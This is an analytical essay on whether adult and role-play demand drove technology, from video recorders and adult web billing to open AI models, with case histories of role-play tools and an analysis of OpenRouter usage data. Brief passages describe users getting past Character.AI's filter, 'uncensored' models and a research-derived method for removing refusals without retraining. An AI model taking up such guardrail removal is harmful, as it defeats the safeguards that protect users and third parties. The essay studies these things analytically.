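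Adult firms' own inventions usually came from problems that were less common in other businesses. Customers often denied a charge when a spouse found it, and some sites had to refund 10–20% of their sales. Card companies were wary of adult sites, so firms such as iBill and CCBill began handling payments for many sites at once, pooling the risk and keeping 12–20%. Adult sites also worked out ways to spot stolen cards, for example by comparing the card's billing address with the location of the customer's computer. Online shops now use similar checks. The podcast calls the billing firms the earliest model for services like PayPal, but says they did not lead directly to those services.

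Advertising followed much the same course. Mainstream sites wouldn't carry pornographic adverts, so Ron Levi, who founded the adult site Cybererotica, paid thousands of small sites to send it visitors. This arrangement is called affiliate marketing. According to the podcast's own history, a sports shop called SportSource was using it in 1994, probably before anyone else, though some in the industry say Levi invented it. Levi has a better claim to an early version of paying only for results. By 1997 Cybererotica was paying its affiliates only when a visitor signed up, and mainstream advertisers didn't adopt similar schemes until the early 2000s. Levi also claims to have invented the confirmation email that new users must click on before they can use a site, though the evidence for that seems to be mainly Levi's word.

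Cornell University's CU-SeeMe program carried live video over the Internet from the early 1990s, so the industry is too generous when it also credits Levi with developing modern live video in May 1997. Adult firms did put money into improving live video. One of them, Virtual Dreams, was spending half of its $700,000 monthly profit on interactive technology, according to American Heritage.

Some of these spillovers were unwelcome. Affiliates were cheap to recruit and hard to supervise, and Edelman describes how some earned their commissions. One firm took over more than 4,500 expired web addresses, including a bicycle repair shop's and a high school's, and sent their visitors to pornography. Others used misspelled versions of children's site addresses, or software that put explicit adverts on people's screens without their consent.

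Edelman's data can't settle whether pornography helped sell broadband, as some people claim. Broadband users outnumbered those on slower connections by 18 to 1 at adult sites in June 2008, and Edelman acknowledges that interest in pornography may have led some of them to get broadband. But few people paid for pornography, so heavy use can bring in very little revenue. That month, 36% of Internet users visited an adult site, while one of the ten largest sellers had only 5.47 subscriptions per 1,000 broadband households over about two years in Utah, the state where it did best.

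Online shopping would surely have developed without adult sites. Netscape had built encryption for commerce in general, and Amazon and its competitors were selling books and CDs within a year or two of the first paid adult sites. The adult industry's most distinctive contribution was learning to sell to customers who might later deny a purchase.

### High-definition discs, 3D and virtual reality

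Later formats fit the saying badly. When Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to replace the DVD in the mid-2000s, many people expected the adult industry's choice to decide the winner, but sources disagree about which format it chose. Edelman, citing a 2006 press report, says that adult studios favoured Blu-ray and that at least some other studios followed them. Digital Trends says that adult producers preferred HD DVD, and that many people therefore expected it to win. The industry may have been divided or changed its mind. Blu-ray won, so if Digital Trends is right, the industry backed the losing format. If Edelman is right, it backed the winner, but other studios did too, and a press report is not enough to show that they followed its lead.

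Explicit films did not save 3D television. Early in the contest between virtual reality headset makers, Digital Trends predicted that price, hardware and ease of use would decide the winner, because the technology was too complex for one type of content to do so. As a forecast, this is weaker evidence than the failure of 3D television.

The history of video on demand suggests that adult demand can even slow a technology's wider adoption. Americans spent $1.7 billion on adult cable and pay-per-view in 2006, according to Edelman's article. In Digital Trends' account, the association with pornography encouraged the mainstream studios to look for other ways of selling films, and on-demand viewing took off only with iTunes and Netflix, which offered no pornography. This is one journalist's interpretation, and slow Internet connections must also have delayed adoption. Still, the general market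 did not grow along with the large adult one.

### Why adult buyers come early

Privacy is the reason historians give most often. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, Coopersmith (2000) argues that people accepted the high initial cost of new technologies in return for easier access and more privacy. In *View in Privacy of Home*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times report, a teacher recalled going to an X-rated cinema and worrying that someone would recognise her. She now rented a tape every few weeks, and a video recorder let her watch it in private.

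Some customers would pay a lot for adult content. According to the podcast, adult tapes could rent for $10 and sell for hundreds of dollars, when mainstream tapes rented for a couple of dollars. Customers also put up with poor quality, waiting for pictures to load over very slow modems and conducting romances on Minitel in plain text. None of these histories compares them with other enthusiasts, such as people who played early computer games, so it isn't clear that they were more patient.

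Adult customers' patience and willingness to pay high prices can explain why they bought early, but not why adult firms invented anything. The firms invented mostly because they were excluded. Card companies and advertisers avoided them, so they built their own billing and marketing, much as lead users build what nobody will sell them. Where adult firms had normal access to a technology, as they did to videocassettes, they mostly used what already existed.

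The effect also wears off. Coopersmith ties pornography's role to a technology's stage of development, and adult content's falling share of videotapes and Minitel traffic is consistent with this. Digital Trends adds that free pornography is now so easy to find that people no longer go to great lengths for it.

### How far the comparison with open models holds

Open-weight models share some of the appeal of earlier technologies. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with a company, just as someone with a video recorder needn't be seen at the cinema. As with earlier technologies, the first users have to put up with some trouble and expense. Most importantly, closed services exclude certain uses, and exclusion led adult firms to build their own technology in the 1990s.

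The comparison with video recorders fails, however, because buyers did not alter the machines. They contributed money, which manufacturers could use to lower prices and design the next model. People who download an open AI model pay its maker nothing, but they can retrain it, merge it with another or write a better program for running it, and publish the result. If adult demand built the open-model ecosystem, much of the contribution would be this kind of work, and videocassette sales can't be used to estimate how much of it to expect. Bulletin boards are a closer match because their users had to give something back, although they mostly gave pictures rather than software.

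The order of events was also different. Adult films filled video shops while Hollywood stayed out of the market, and the general public came later. Most people first used chatbots through closed services, which helped with homework and emails from the start. So chatbots didn't depend on demand for adult content until a wider public arrived. That demand could still have sustained the narrower business of running models at home, where there was less early competition for ordinary users.

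The worry about misuse also has an old parallel. In February 1980 the FBI arrested 54 people over illegal pornography and pirated films. Lennon's report describes an alleged copying centre in Los Angeles that dealt in both, since the same recorders could duplicate *Star Wars* or an adult film. But those recorders only made more copies of existing films, whereas an altered model may do something the original would have refused to do, and its user can give it to anyone.

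## Case histories of AI tools built for role-play and adult images

The programmers who built AI role-play software left dated code, release notes and, quite often, a paragraph about why they had started. That is more evidence than survives from people who bought X-rated videocassettes in 1979, who left little besides sales figures. The programmers' records make it possible to test link 3 one tool at a time, by asking who made each tool, whether a refusal prompted them, and whether anyone outside role-play ended up using it.

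### AI Dungeon, NovelAI and KoboldAI

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched the text adventure game AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that the game first ran on an older OpenAI model with open weights and attracted 100,000 players that month. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, which OpenAI sold only as a service. OpenAI made most customers filter out sexual content but exempted Latitude, so players had one of the best closed models of the time with few restrictions. Erotica was a popular use. A player who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories checked 188,000 of them and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31%.

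In spring 2021 OpenAI discovered that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories involving children, and told Latitude to act. Latitude later explained in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it agreed with the ban but had to either write its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. Latitude wrote its own and first tested it on 26 April without announcing the test to players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

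The filter worked badly, flagging an "8-year-old laptop" and automatically banning some players. Latitude's staff also began reading flagged private stories. Players then found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, which meant some people had lost their accounts over text the model had produced by itself.

Latitude promised throughout to keep allowing consensual adult content, and much of the players' anger was about false alarms and privacy. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes an agreement from August 2021 under which requests that set off OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own, slower models. Some of the refused demand therefore moved to another model inside the same game, without players having to leave or download anything. Latitude ended manual review the same month and later changed its main AI supplier. Under its more recent policy,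 unpublished single-player stories in AI Dungeon are never moderated.

Other players went to NovelAI, a story-writing service that launched on 28 April 2021, two days after the filter test. CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted it, says the team had a working prototype within two days of joining forces. NovelAI advertised encrypted stories and "infinite freedom", let newcomers import their old files, and soon had 40,000 registered users, more than 10,000 of them active subscribers. OpenAI had put AI Dungeon's audience at over 20,000 players a day. CoreWeave was promoting a customer, but the timing and the import feature strongly suggest that many of NovelAI's users came from AI Dungeon.

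NovelAI's early models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open-weight models from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. NovelAI sold access to its versions but kept the weights private, so its customers were using another closed service with looser rules. AI Dungeon players who paid for NovelAI funded the fine-tuning of open models, but this added little to what other people could download.

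KoboldAI was free and ran on the user's own computer. The oldest files in an early copy of its code date from 2 May 2021. In the notes to KoboldAI (2021), the developer said it was meant to provide a smoother interface than the command-line programs then available, and didn't mention filters. The developer also explained there how to import stories from AI Dungeon, which suggests that he or she expected AI Dungeon players to use it. To run GPT-Neo, users needed a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, or they could use one of Google's through a free online service.

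To work around that hardware limit, KoboldAI's version 1.17 let users put as many of a model's layers as would fit on the graphics card and leave the rest to the main processor, or split the model across several cards. Most programs for running models at home now do something similar. Earlier, in January 2021, Microsoft researchers had published ZeRO-Offload, which used ordinary memory to relieve the graphics card when training models.

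The KoboldAI community also used the AI Horde, a network on which volunteers lend their graphics cards to strangers. Image-makers used the network too. Its developer, dbzer0, designed it around a kind of credit called "kudos".

KoboldAI's most useful contribution to people who don't role-play may have come through a developer known as 0cc4m. In 2023, 0cc4m published a version of KoboldAI that could run models compressed to 4 bits. In January 2024, 0cc4m added code to llama.cpp, one of the main engines for running models at home, that lets it use graphics cards from almost any manufacturer. A student summarising lecture notes benefits as much as a role-player does. But Nomic, a company that makes general-purpose AI software, contributed a separate version within days, so llama.cpp would probably have gained the feature without KoboldAI.

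### Character.AI, Pygmalion and SillyTavern

Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, let people chat with characters that they or other users had invented, but it filtered sexual content. In January 2023 the company told users on Reddit that pornography "will not be supported at any point in the future", as quoted in PiunikaWeb's *Character.AI NSFW toggle could eventually become a premium perk* (2023). Over the next three months, more than 20,000 people signed a petition for an optional adult mode. Some users found they could get past the filter with enough patience, and others looked at rival services such as Chai.

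The filter also bothered people who weren't looking for sex. In 2024 a user complained that a character from the game *Street Fighter* would no longer fight, according to 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*. Character.AI denied making major changes. 404 Media also found that many people frustrated with such filters were making their own chatbots from open models on the site Chub.ai, though this took more technical skill.

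Pygmalion is the clearest case of a refusal leading people to build a model. In a guide first posted on 21 December 2022, its makers described themselves as users of two boards on the forum 4chan who had been "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services" and wanted to make their own conversational AI. They didn't name Character.AI or mention sex in that passage, but they described link 3 very directly.

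The group published models with between 350 million and 13 billion weights. It didn't train the largest of these from nothing. The 7-billion-weight version, for example, was a fine-tune of Meta's LLaMA, as Neko-Institute-of-Science's *Pygmalion 7B* records. The volunteers contributed dialogue data and training, both of which make a model better at staying in character and neither of which helps much with anything else. (Criminals have used Pygmalion too.)

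TavernAI, by a developer called Humi, was an "adventure chat" front end, the interface where users type their messages. It worked with KoboldAI, NovelAI, Pygmalion and OpenAI's models. In February 2023 other hobbyists copied its code and began developing it separately as SillyTavern. More than 300 people have contributed to SillyTavern, and its developers say they aim to give users as much control as possible over their prompts.

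That goal doesn't require open weights. An early description of SillyTavern lists OpenAI's service as a supported source of text alongside KoboldAI, so someone could use the program every day without downloading a model. SillyTavern is good evidence that role-players build software, but weaker evidence that they build it for open models. Its features for managing characters are also of little use in an office. Anyone can use it for ordinary chat, but simpler programs exist for people who want only that.

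### MythoMax and the case for unlocking

In August 2023 a hobbyist called Gryphe released MythoMax, a merge of two models that hobbyists had derived from Meta's Llama 2. Gryphe thought one of them understood prompts well and the other wrote well, and wanted a model that did both. A simple merge uses one ratio throughout. Gryphe gave each of the model's 363 tables of weights its own, so that table *i* became

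Wᵢ = αᵢAᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)Bᵢ

where A and B are the two parent models. The ratios favoured the first parent near the model's input and the second near its output. Gryphe recommended the result for role-play and story-writing, and several commercial chat applications adopted it.

Gryphe thought the model's quality confirmed the theory behind the ratios, but didn't publish a comparison with a plain average of the same parents. Researchers had merged models before role-players did. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of fine-tuned models to make image recognition more accurate, and the merging techniques that Lin and colleagues single out, such as Task Arithmetic and TIES, also come from academic papers. Hobbyists took up merging eagerly and tried far more combinations than a laboratory would have.

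The programmer Eric Hartford was unusually explicit about why he made models that refuse less. In his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, he argued that guardrails interfere with writing novels that have evil characters and with erotic role-play, which he called a legitimate and legal use. He also argued that people should control the software running on their own computers, and that a model without built-in refusals is a better starting point for anyone who wants to add different ones. Restricted uses were therefore only part of his motive.

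A cheaper way to remove guardrails came out of research into how models and their safety training work. Scientists found that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity. Lin and colleagues explain that other people then used this finding to make models stop refusing without any further training. Hobbyists spread the method.

### SuperHOT and longer context

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. The first LLaMA models, released in early 2023, could handle 2,048 tokens, perhaps three or four pages; in October 2026 the largest hosted models could handle about 1 million, according to Bansal, in *LLM context window*. Short windows are a particular nuisance in role-play. After an hour's conversation the beginning no longer fits, so a model playing a detective loses early details such as who hired him.

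In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev published a way to extend LLaMA's context window to about 8,000 tokens. The method came with SuperHOT, an adapter that kaiokendev described as focused on sexual content. Within days researchers at Meta published the same idea. If they had taken it from SuperHOT, work on erotic fiction would have contributed to research at one of the world's largest AI laboratories.

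The idea is simple. LLaMA gives every token a position number and uses the distance between positions to work out how words relate. In training it saw only positions 0 to 2,047. At position 3,000 the calculation can produce enormous values, and the output turns to nonsense. Position interpolation squeezes the numbers back into the familiar range. If L is the old window and L′ the new one, the model treats position m as

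m × L / L′.

A model's context can be extended from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 by dividing every position by four, so that token 8,000 gets position 2,000 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The model was never trained on fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on, and a little fine-tuning is enough for it to adjust.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, tested the method by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between (lower is better). The smallest LLaMA scored 7.20 on books at its normal window and over 1,000 at twice that length. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with squeezed positions, it scored 6.95 at 8,192 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 7.69 after 10,000 steps.

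The paper acknowledges SuperHOT as concurrent work. Chen and colleagues write that they learned of kaiokendev's blog post just before releasing their own results. We have only their word for this, but it is believable because they had done more than would easily fit into a few days. They had extended models of up to 65 billion weights, some of them on 128 data-centre graphics processors, and had worked out a mathematical bound to explain why squeezing positions into the trained range is more stable than running past it. They also noted that hobbyists had made the method work with LoRA, which needs much less computing power than the full fine-tuning they had used.

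*Extending LLMs’ Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) cites kaiokendev and Chen together for position interpolation. *LLM Context Length Extension* quotes a Reddit post whose author improves on kaiokendev's hobbyist version by changing the amount of squeezing as the text grows. That author and others later wrote up a further refinement, YaRN, with academic colleagues. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all used YaRN in open-weight models.

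SuperHOT therefore contributed to the development of a standard technique, but it was not necessary. Without it, the Reddit programmers could have started from Meta's paper about a week later.

### Min-p and other ways of choosing words

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate step called sampling picks the next one. Always picking the most likely token makes the prose dull and repetitive, but drawing freely from the whole vocabulary sooner or later produces gibberish. People who write fiction with models care more about this tradeoff than people who use them for tasks like fixing spreadsheets.

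The usual compromise, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a set total, such as 90%. Min-p sampling, which a hobbyist called kalomaze introduced in 2023, keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's.

For the unfinished sentence "Behind the door she found a", a model might give "letter" 20%, "body" 15%, "cat" 10% and "stranger" 5%, and spread the other 50% over thousands of words with no more than 1% each. With the fraction set at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so only the four named words remain. Their chances total 50%, so the program doubles them to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and draws one word. Top-p at 90% would have to keep at least 40 of the unlikely words to reach its total. After "Once upon a", where "time" might have 95%, the cutoff rises to 9.5% and only "time" is left. Min-p therefore allows more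 variety when many continuations are reasonable than when only one is.

Kalomaze presented min-p as a fix for top-p, not as a tool for any particular kind of text. It first reached users through a modified version of KoboldCpp, a program built on llama.cpp and suited to fiction. It soon became an option in llama.cpp itself and in the standard software companies use to serve models. KoboldAI already offered a close forerunner, top-a, whose cutoff depends on the square of the top probability.

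Researchers disagree about whether min-p is better than other sampling methods. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported in *Turning Up the Heat* that it improved both quality and diversity, especially at settings that make a model's output more random. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed their data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found no reliable advantage once each method got the same amount of tuning. Min-p's wide adoption shows that people like having the option, which is enough to establish a spillover but not to show that it was large.

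The programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann introduced two later methods, DRY and XTC, in 2024. DRY makes a word less likely if it would continue a phrase that has already appeared. XTC, which he designed to break clichés, sometimes removes the most predictable choices so the model has to use a less obvious one. Both began in software popular with role-players and later moved into llama.cpp. Weidmann has since published a program that automates guardrail removal.

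Samplers fit the lead-user theory better than any other tool in these histories. Role-players notice stale prose after hundreds of pages, one person can write a fix in a few days, and the fix works on any model.

### Image models and the NovelAI leak

Stable Diffusion, an image model from German academics and the companies Runway and Stability AI, became available for download in August 2022. A programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 soon published a general-purpose web interface for it. The interface included tools for enlarging photographs and repairing faces, and people used it to make landscapes as well as pornography. The developer of one of the main interfaces for language models later set out to build an equivalent of AUTOMATIC1111's interface for text generation.

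NovelAI had been trying out Stable Diffusion to illustrate its users' stories. On 3 October 2022 it launched its own version, trained on pictures from Danbooru, an anime image site whose volunteers label images in detail, including their sexual content. Three days later somebody stole and leaked NovelAI's software and the model's weights. AUTOMATIC1111 quickly added support for features of the leaked model, and hobbyists merged its weights into many of the anime models that followed.

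The leak complicates the idea that demand pays for shared tools. Subscribers, some of whom had left AI Dungeon because of its filter, had funded a proprietary model that became common property through theft. NovelAI also shared some of its work deliberately. Stable Diffusion's makers had cropped its training pictures to squares, so it tended to draw people without heads or feet. NovelAI avoided most of the cropping by sorting its training pictures into groups of similar shape, and it published an explanation and the code. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Stability AI's next major model, reports using the same approach and cites NovelAI's post on it.

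That is the best-documented spillover in these histories, because the company that benefited named its source. The role of restricted uses is less clear, since NovelAI's customers wanted complete figures whether clothed or nude, and Podell and colleagues described the approach as already common practice.

Pony Diffusion began as a model for fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. For its sixth version, released around the start of 2024, a developer known as AstraliteHeart retrained SDXL on about 2.6 million cartoon, anime and animal-character pictures, split roughly evenly between safe, suggestive and explicit. AstraliteHeart advertised it for both innocent and sexual images. The retraining changed SDXL so much that adapters made for one model often worked poorly on the other, so hobbyists made separate adapters for Pony.

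Among its successors, Illustrious came from OnomaAI, a South Korean company working on comics, and a volunteer group trained NoobAI from it. The seventh version of Pony used a different open model, AuraFlow. All of these models help people draw characters but are not much use for anything else.

Companies developed open video models for other customers, and people making pornography began using them after release. Tencent released HunyuanVideo in December 2024, Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025, and Lightricks, which makes photo and video editing apps, published the weights of LTX-2 in January 2026. The journalist Emanuel Maiberg (2025) reported in *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* that people were sharing pornographic adapters for Wan about a day after its release. These users came too late to have motivated Wan's development, though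 their adapters may have made it more popular.

### Tools that came from elsewhere

The methods behind most of this activity came from people trying to save memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at Microsoft to adapt GPT-3 without storing a complete copy of it for every task. The method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA became a hobbyists' tool for images only in December 2022, when the programmer Simo Ryu adapted it to Stable Diffusion. Ryu's stated reasons were speed and small, easily shared files.

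GPTQ, the 4-bit format that 0cc4m brought to KoboldAI, came from researchers in Austria and Switzerland. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) showed that the method could compress a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one data-centre graphics processor. It rounds each table of weights a little at a time, adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded to make up for the errors so far.

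Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), at the University of Washington, combined the two ideas in *QLoRA*. They kept the main model frozen at 4 bits and trained a LoRA adapter on top. This cut the graphics memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB. They wanted researchers without a large budget to be able to fine-tune large models.

Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening in March 2023 to see whether LLaMA would run on a MacBook, and it ran with 4-bit quantization. Much of the software people now use to run models at home depends on llama.cpp, including KoboldCpp, which KoboldAI offers both as a fiction front end and as a general server.

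Role-players adopted LoRA, GPTQ, QLoRA and llama.cpp early and improved some of them, but all four were first created for reasons unrelated to refusals. This is a serious problem for the strong version of link 3. Far fewer people could have adapted or run a role-play model at home without these tools, whereas losing SillyTavern and Pony Diffusion would barely affect a programmer who wants a private coding assistant.

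| Tool | Maker | Stated motive | First users | Later general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoboldAI | Anonymous hobbyist | A smoother interface | Story-writers, including AI Dungeon players | Some, through KoboldCpp and 0cc4m's graphics code |
| NovelAI | Anlatan, a startup | Private storytelling without limits | Story-writers, including AI Dungeon players | Stability AI adopted its way of sorting training pictures |
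| Pygmalion | 4chan users | Freedom that other chatbots denied them | Role-players | Little |
| SillyTavern | Hobbyists | Control over prompts | Role-players | Some, mostly among hobbyists |
| SuperHOT | kaiokendev | Sexual fiction with a longer memory | Role-players | Wide, but Meta had the same method |
| MythoMax | Gryphe | Role-play and story-writing | Role-players | Commercial chat applications |
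| Min-p | kalomaze | A repair to top-p sampling | Fiction writers | An option in most engines |
| Stable Diffusion web interface | AUTOMATIC1111 | An interface for image-making | Image hobbyists | Wide |
| Pony Diffusion | AstraliteHeart | Cartoon characters, innocent and explicit | Fan artists | Little outside illustration |
| LoRA | Microsoft | Cheaper adaptation of GPT-3 | Researchers and companies | Very wide |
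| GPTQ | Academics | Large models on less hardware | Researchers | Wide |
| QLoRA | Academics | Fine-tuning on one graphics processor | Researchers | Wide |
| llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov | LLaMA on a MacBook | Programmers | Very wide |

The table can't show what share of all tools came from restricted demand, because its rows are famous examples and half were chosen because role-players or adult-image makers used them. Thousands of adapters and abandoned programs never became well known enough for anyone to record their history. Stated motives are also imperfect evidence. KoboldAI's developer wrote about a smoother interface while building an importer for AI Dungeon's players, and someone who mainly wanted erotica might prefer to talk about creativity or control. On 4chan, people might instead exaggerate censorship as a motive, because complaining about it is a good way to recruit volunteers.

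Judging whether a tool would have appeared without role-players is harder still. For both position interpolation and llama.cpp's graphics code, a company published its own version within days. This is close to a natural experiment, and it shows that neither tool depended on role-players. There is no similar evidence for samplers such as DRY and XTC. Perhaps no company would have written them, or perhaps one would have done so a year later.

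## What usage records show about demand

The case histories show that role-players built tools, but not how many people use open models for role-play or how much of it is sexual. Companies that host models are better placed to measure this. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. Customers can switch models in seconds, so if refusals drive people from closed models to open ones, the shift should be easier to see there than almost anywhere else.

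### What the OpenRouter study measured

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The researchers had only metadata, such as which model handled a request, when, and how many tokens went in and came out. They could not read the prompts or responses.

The study categorized usage with topic labels that OpenRouter had produced by running Google's text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, perhaps 200 words, and assigned topics from a fixed list that included role-playing games, programming and adult content. The study ignored labels with confidence scores below 0.5. Consistent labels exist only from May 2025, so the topic findings cover roughly the last seven months of the 13-month study.

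Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed, and programming made up another 15–20%. The Chinese company DeepSeek had the most traffic of any open-model developer, and role-play, casual chat and entertainment together often made up more than two thirds of its models' use. Closed models lost much of their share of role-play during 2025.

| Models | Share of role-play tokens, May 2025 | Share in late 2025 |
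|---|---|---|
| Closed | 70% | 42% |
| Open, made outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open, made in China | 8% | 15% (the remainder) |

These are shares of tokens, not of people, and role-play uses a lot of tokens. As the front end sends the whole story back to the model at every turn, the same words count again and again. Suppose that a character description takes 1,000 tokens, the user writes 50 tokens each turn and the model replies with 250. After 100 turns the story is 30,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 1.6 million. Someone who asks 100 unrelated questions of the same length uses 30,000. A fairly small number of devoted role-players could therefore account for half of all open-model tokens. (Programmers inflate their share in a similar way, by sending large amounts of code with each request.)

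The classifier may also mistake business requests for role-play. It processes only 1,000 characters, and many business applications begin every request with an instruction such as "You are a friendly hotel receptionist".

### How much of the role-play is sexual

It is tempting to read the 52% as a measure of demand for erotica. But of all role-play tokens, on open and closed models together, only 15.4% had the "Adult" label. Nearly 60% had the label for role-playing games and 15.6% the one for writers' resources. If role-play on open models is as likely to be adult as role-play in general, labelled adult use comes to

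0.52 × 0.154 = 0.08,

or about 8% of open-model tokens.

The assumption matters because refusals by closed models should make role-play on open models more sexual than average. The study doesn't report the adult share separately for open and closed models, but its other figures can be used to calculate an upper limit for open models. If open models handle a fraction *s* of all role-play and every adult token is among them, then 0.154/*s* of their role-play is adult. In late 2025 *s* was 0.58, so at most 27% of open-model role-play and 14% of all open-model tokens were adult. In May *s* was only 0.30, which raises those limits to 51% and 27%.

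Aubakirova and colleagues published two versions of the study that define role-play differently. One includes Google's adult topic in the role-play category. In the web version, they list it as a separate category but still report that 15.4% of role-play is adult. If the 52% excludes adult content, role-play including adult content accounts for 0.52/(1 − 0.154), or 61%, of open-model tokens, and the adult part accounts for 9.5% of those tokens.

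| Assumption | Labelled adult share of open-model tokens |
|---|---|
| All adult role-play is on closed models | 0% |
| Open models match the average | 8% |
| Open models match the average, and the 52% leaves adult content out | 9.5% |
| All adult role-play is on open models, late 2025 split | 14% |
| All adult role-play is on open models, May 2025 split | 27% |

The top and bottom rows are extreme cases. About 8–14% seems the most reasonable reading if the labels are right, but they could be wrong in either direction. A role-play front end usually sends the character's description first, and that may fill the 1,000 characters the classifier reads. If the description is harmless, a later sex scene may never reach the classifier. An explicit description could cause many requests to be labeled "Adult" even when the scene itself isn't sexual.

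OpenRouter labelled only the prompts of users who had agreed to it in return for a discount. People writing erotica might be less willing to agree, which would make the adult figure too low. But role-players who use a lot of tokens benefit more from a discount, which could make role-play as a whole look too large.

The 8% figure also doesn't measure how much open-model use other services would have refused, because closed models may accept some adult requests and refuse violent scenes that the classifier labels as a game. It does suggest that most role-play on OpenRouter isn't explicitly sexual, at least in its opening lines.

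### Problems inside the study

Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. According to a chart caption, role-play was about evenly divided between Chinese and non-Chinese open models by late 2025, but figures in the text imply 15% and 43%. The study calls 39% of Chinese open-model use a "majority". It also reports a programming share for early 2025, before consistent labels existed.

A more important problem is that the role-play figures for DeepSeek and for Chinese open models overall seem inconsistent. The study puts role-play at about 33% of the use of Chinese open models. DeepSeek processed 14.4 trillion tokens, about 62% of the 23.3 trillion that went to the five Chinese makers among the ten largest makers of open models. If two thirds of DeepSeek's use was role-play, that alone would be 41% of the five makers' total, even if nobody role-played with the other four. The figures cover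 different periods, and the DeepSeek figure includes casual chat, so they may not actually conflict, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

Three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter makes money when customers spread their spending over many models, so it could benefit from the study's conclusion that no single model suits every use. It's less clear that either firm would gain from exaggerating the amount of role-play, which isn't an obvious selling point for business customers.

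The study calls OpenRouter's data representative in one place and a "partial view" in another. The second description is safer because OpenRouter handled only roughly 1% of the world's AI traffic in mid-2026, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*.

### Whether refusals moved people to open models

Closed models' share of role-play fell from 70% to 42%, which looks like an example of link 2. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to role-players partly because content filters restrict them less. However, they had no data on refusals, and a16z's *State of AI*, the firm's presentation of the study, lists why role-play dominates as a question for future research.

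Closed models' share of role-play fell from 70% to 42% between May and late 2025, but they may not have lost any role-players. If total role-play grew by more than 67% over that period, closed models handled more of it at the end than at the start (0.70/0.42 = 1.67). The study doesn't give the growth in role-play, but OpenRouter as a whole was growing fast. The share could have fallen because new users started with open models, even if no existing users left closed ones.

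Price is another explanation. In the study, a million tokens cost an average of $0.39 with one popular DeepSeek model and $1.96 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At those prices, the 100-turn story described above would cost about $0.64 with DeepSeek and $3.17 with Claude, or about $19 and $95 a month for someone who role-plays like that every evening. Aubakirova and colleagues found that price explained little of the difference in use between models overall, but they thought hobbyists were very sensitive to it, and role-play was among the cheaper uses per token.

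Different open models have different uses, which suggests that people didn't choose them mainly because they were open. Programming made up 40–60% of the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, which are just as open as DeepSeek's. Role-players seem to have liked something about DeepSeek in particular, perhaps its prose, its price or how rarely it refused their requests.

The best test of whether refusals caused the shift would be to compare adult and non-adult role-play. If they did, adult role-play should have moved to open models earlier or further than adventure games did. OpenRouter presumably has the labels to check this, but the study doesn't make the comparison. Without it, the 2025 data are only weak evidence for displacement.

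### Most of these role-players used unmodified models

Link 3 depends on people building or paying for tools that change models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that only one of the 529 models available on OpenRouter on 3 October 2025 was uncensored. Few role-players on the site can therefore have used a model that someone had altered to stop refusing.

The study's list of the largest makers by tokens processed, rather than by number of models, makes it unlikely that any one hobbyist's modified model had a lot of traffic. The top ten were all companies, mostly well-known developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The tenth processed 0.82 trillion tokens, against DeepSeek's 14.4 trillion, and no hobbyist who published a modified model can have processed more than the tenth. Hobbyists' fine-tunes and merges may still have handled a fair amount of role-play between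 them, since many are meant for fiction but not labeled uncensored. One of the ten, the German consultancy TNG, is known for merging DeepSeek's models, so at least one company's merge found a large audience.

The finding suggests that people who want fewer refusals often don't need an unlocked model. A hosting company can offer an open model without the maker's filters, and the model's own training may allow a good deal of fiction. A role-player who leaves a closed service for an unmodified DeepSeek model is evidence for link 2, but gives nobody a reason to develop ways to remove guardrails.

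These users also do not need quantization. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was popular with role-players in 2026, has 284 billion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, it needs about 142 GB of memory, roughly nine times what a good gaming card holds. Its users therefore rely on data centres, and they pay hosting companies and OpenRouter for access.

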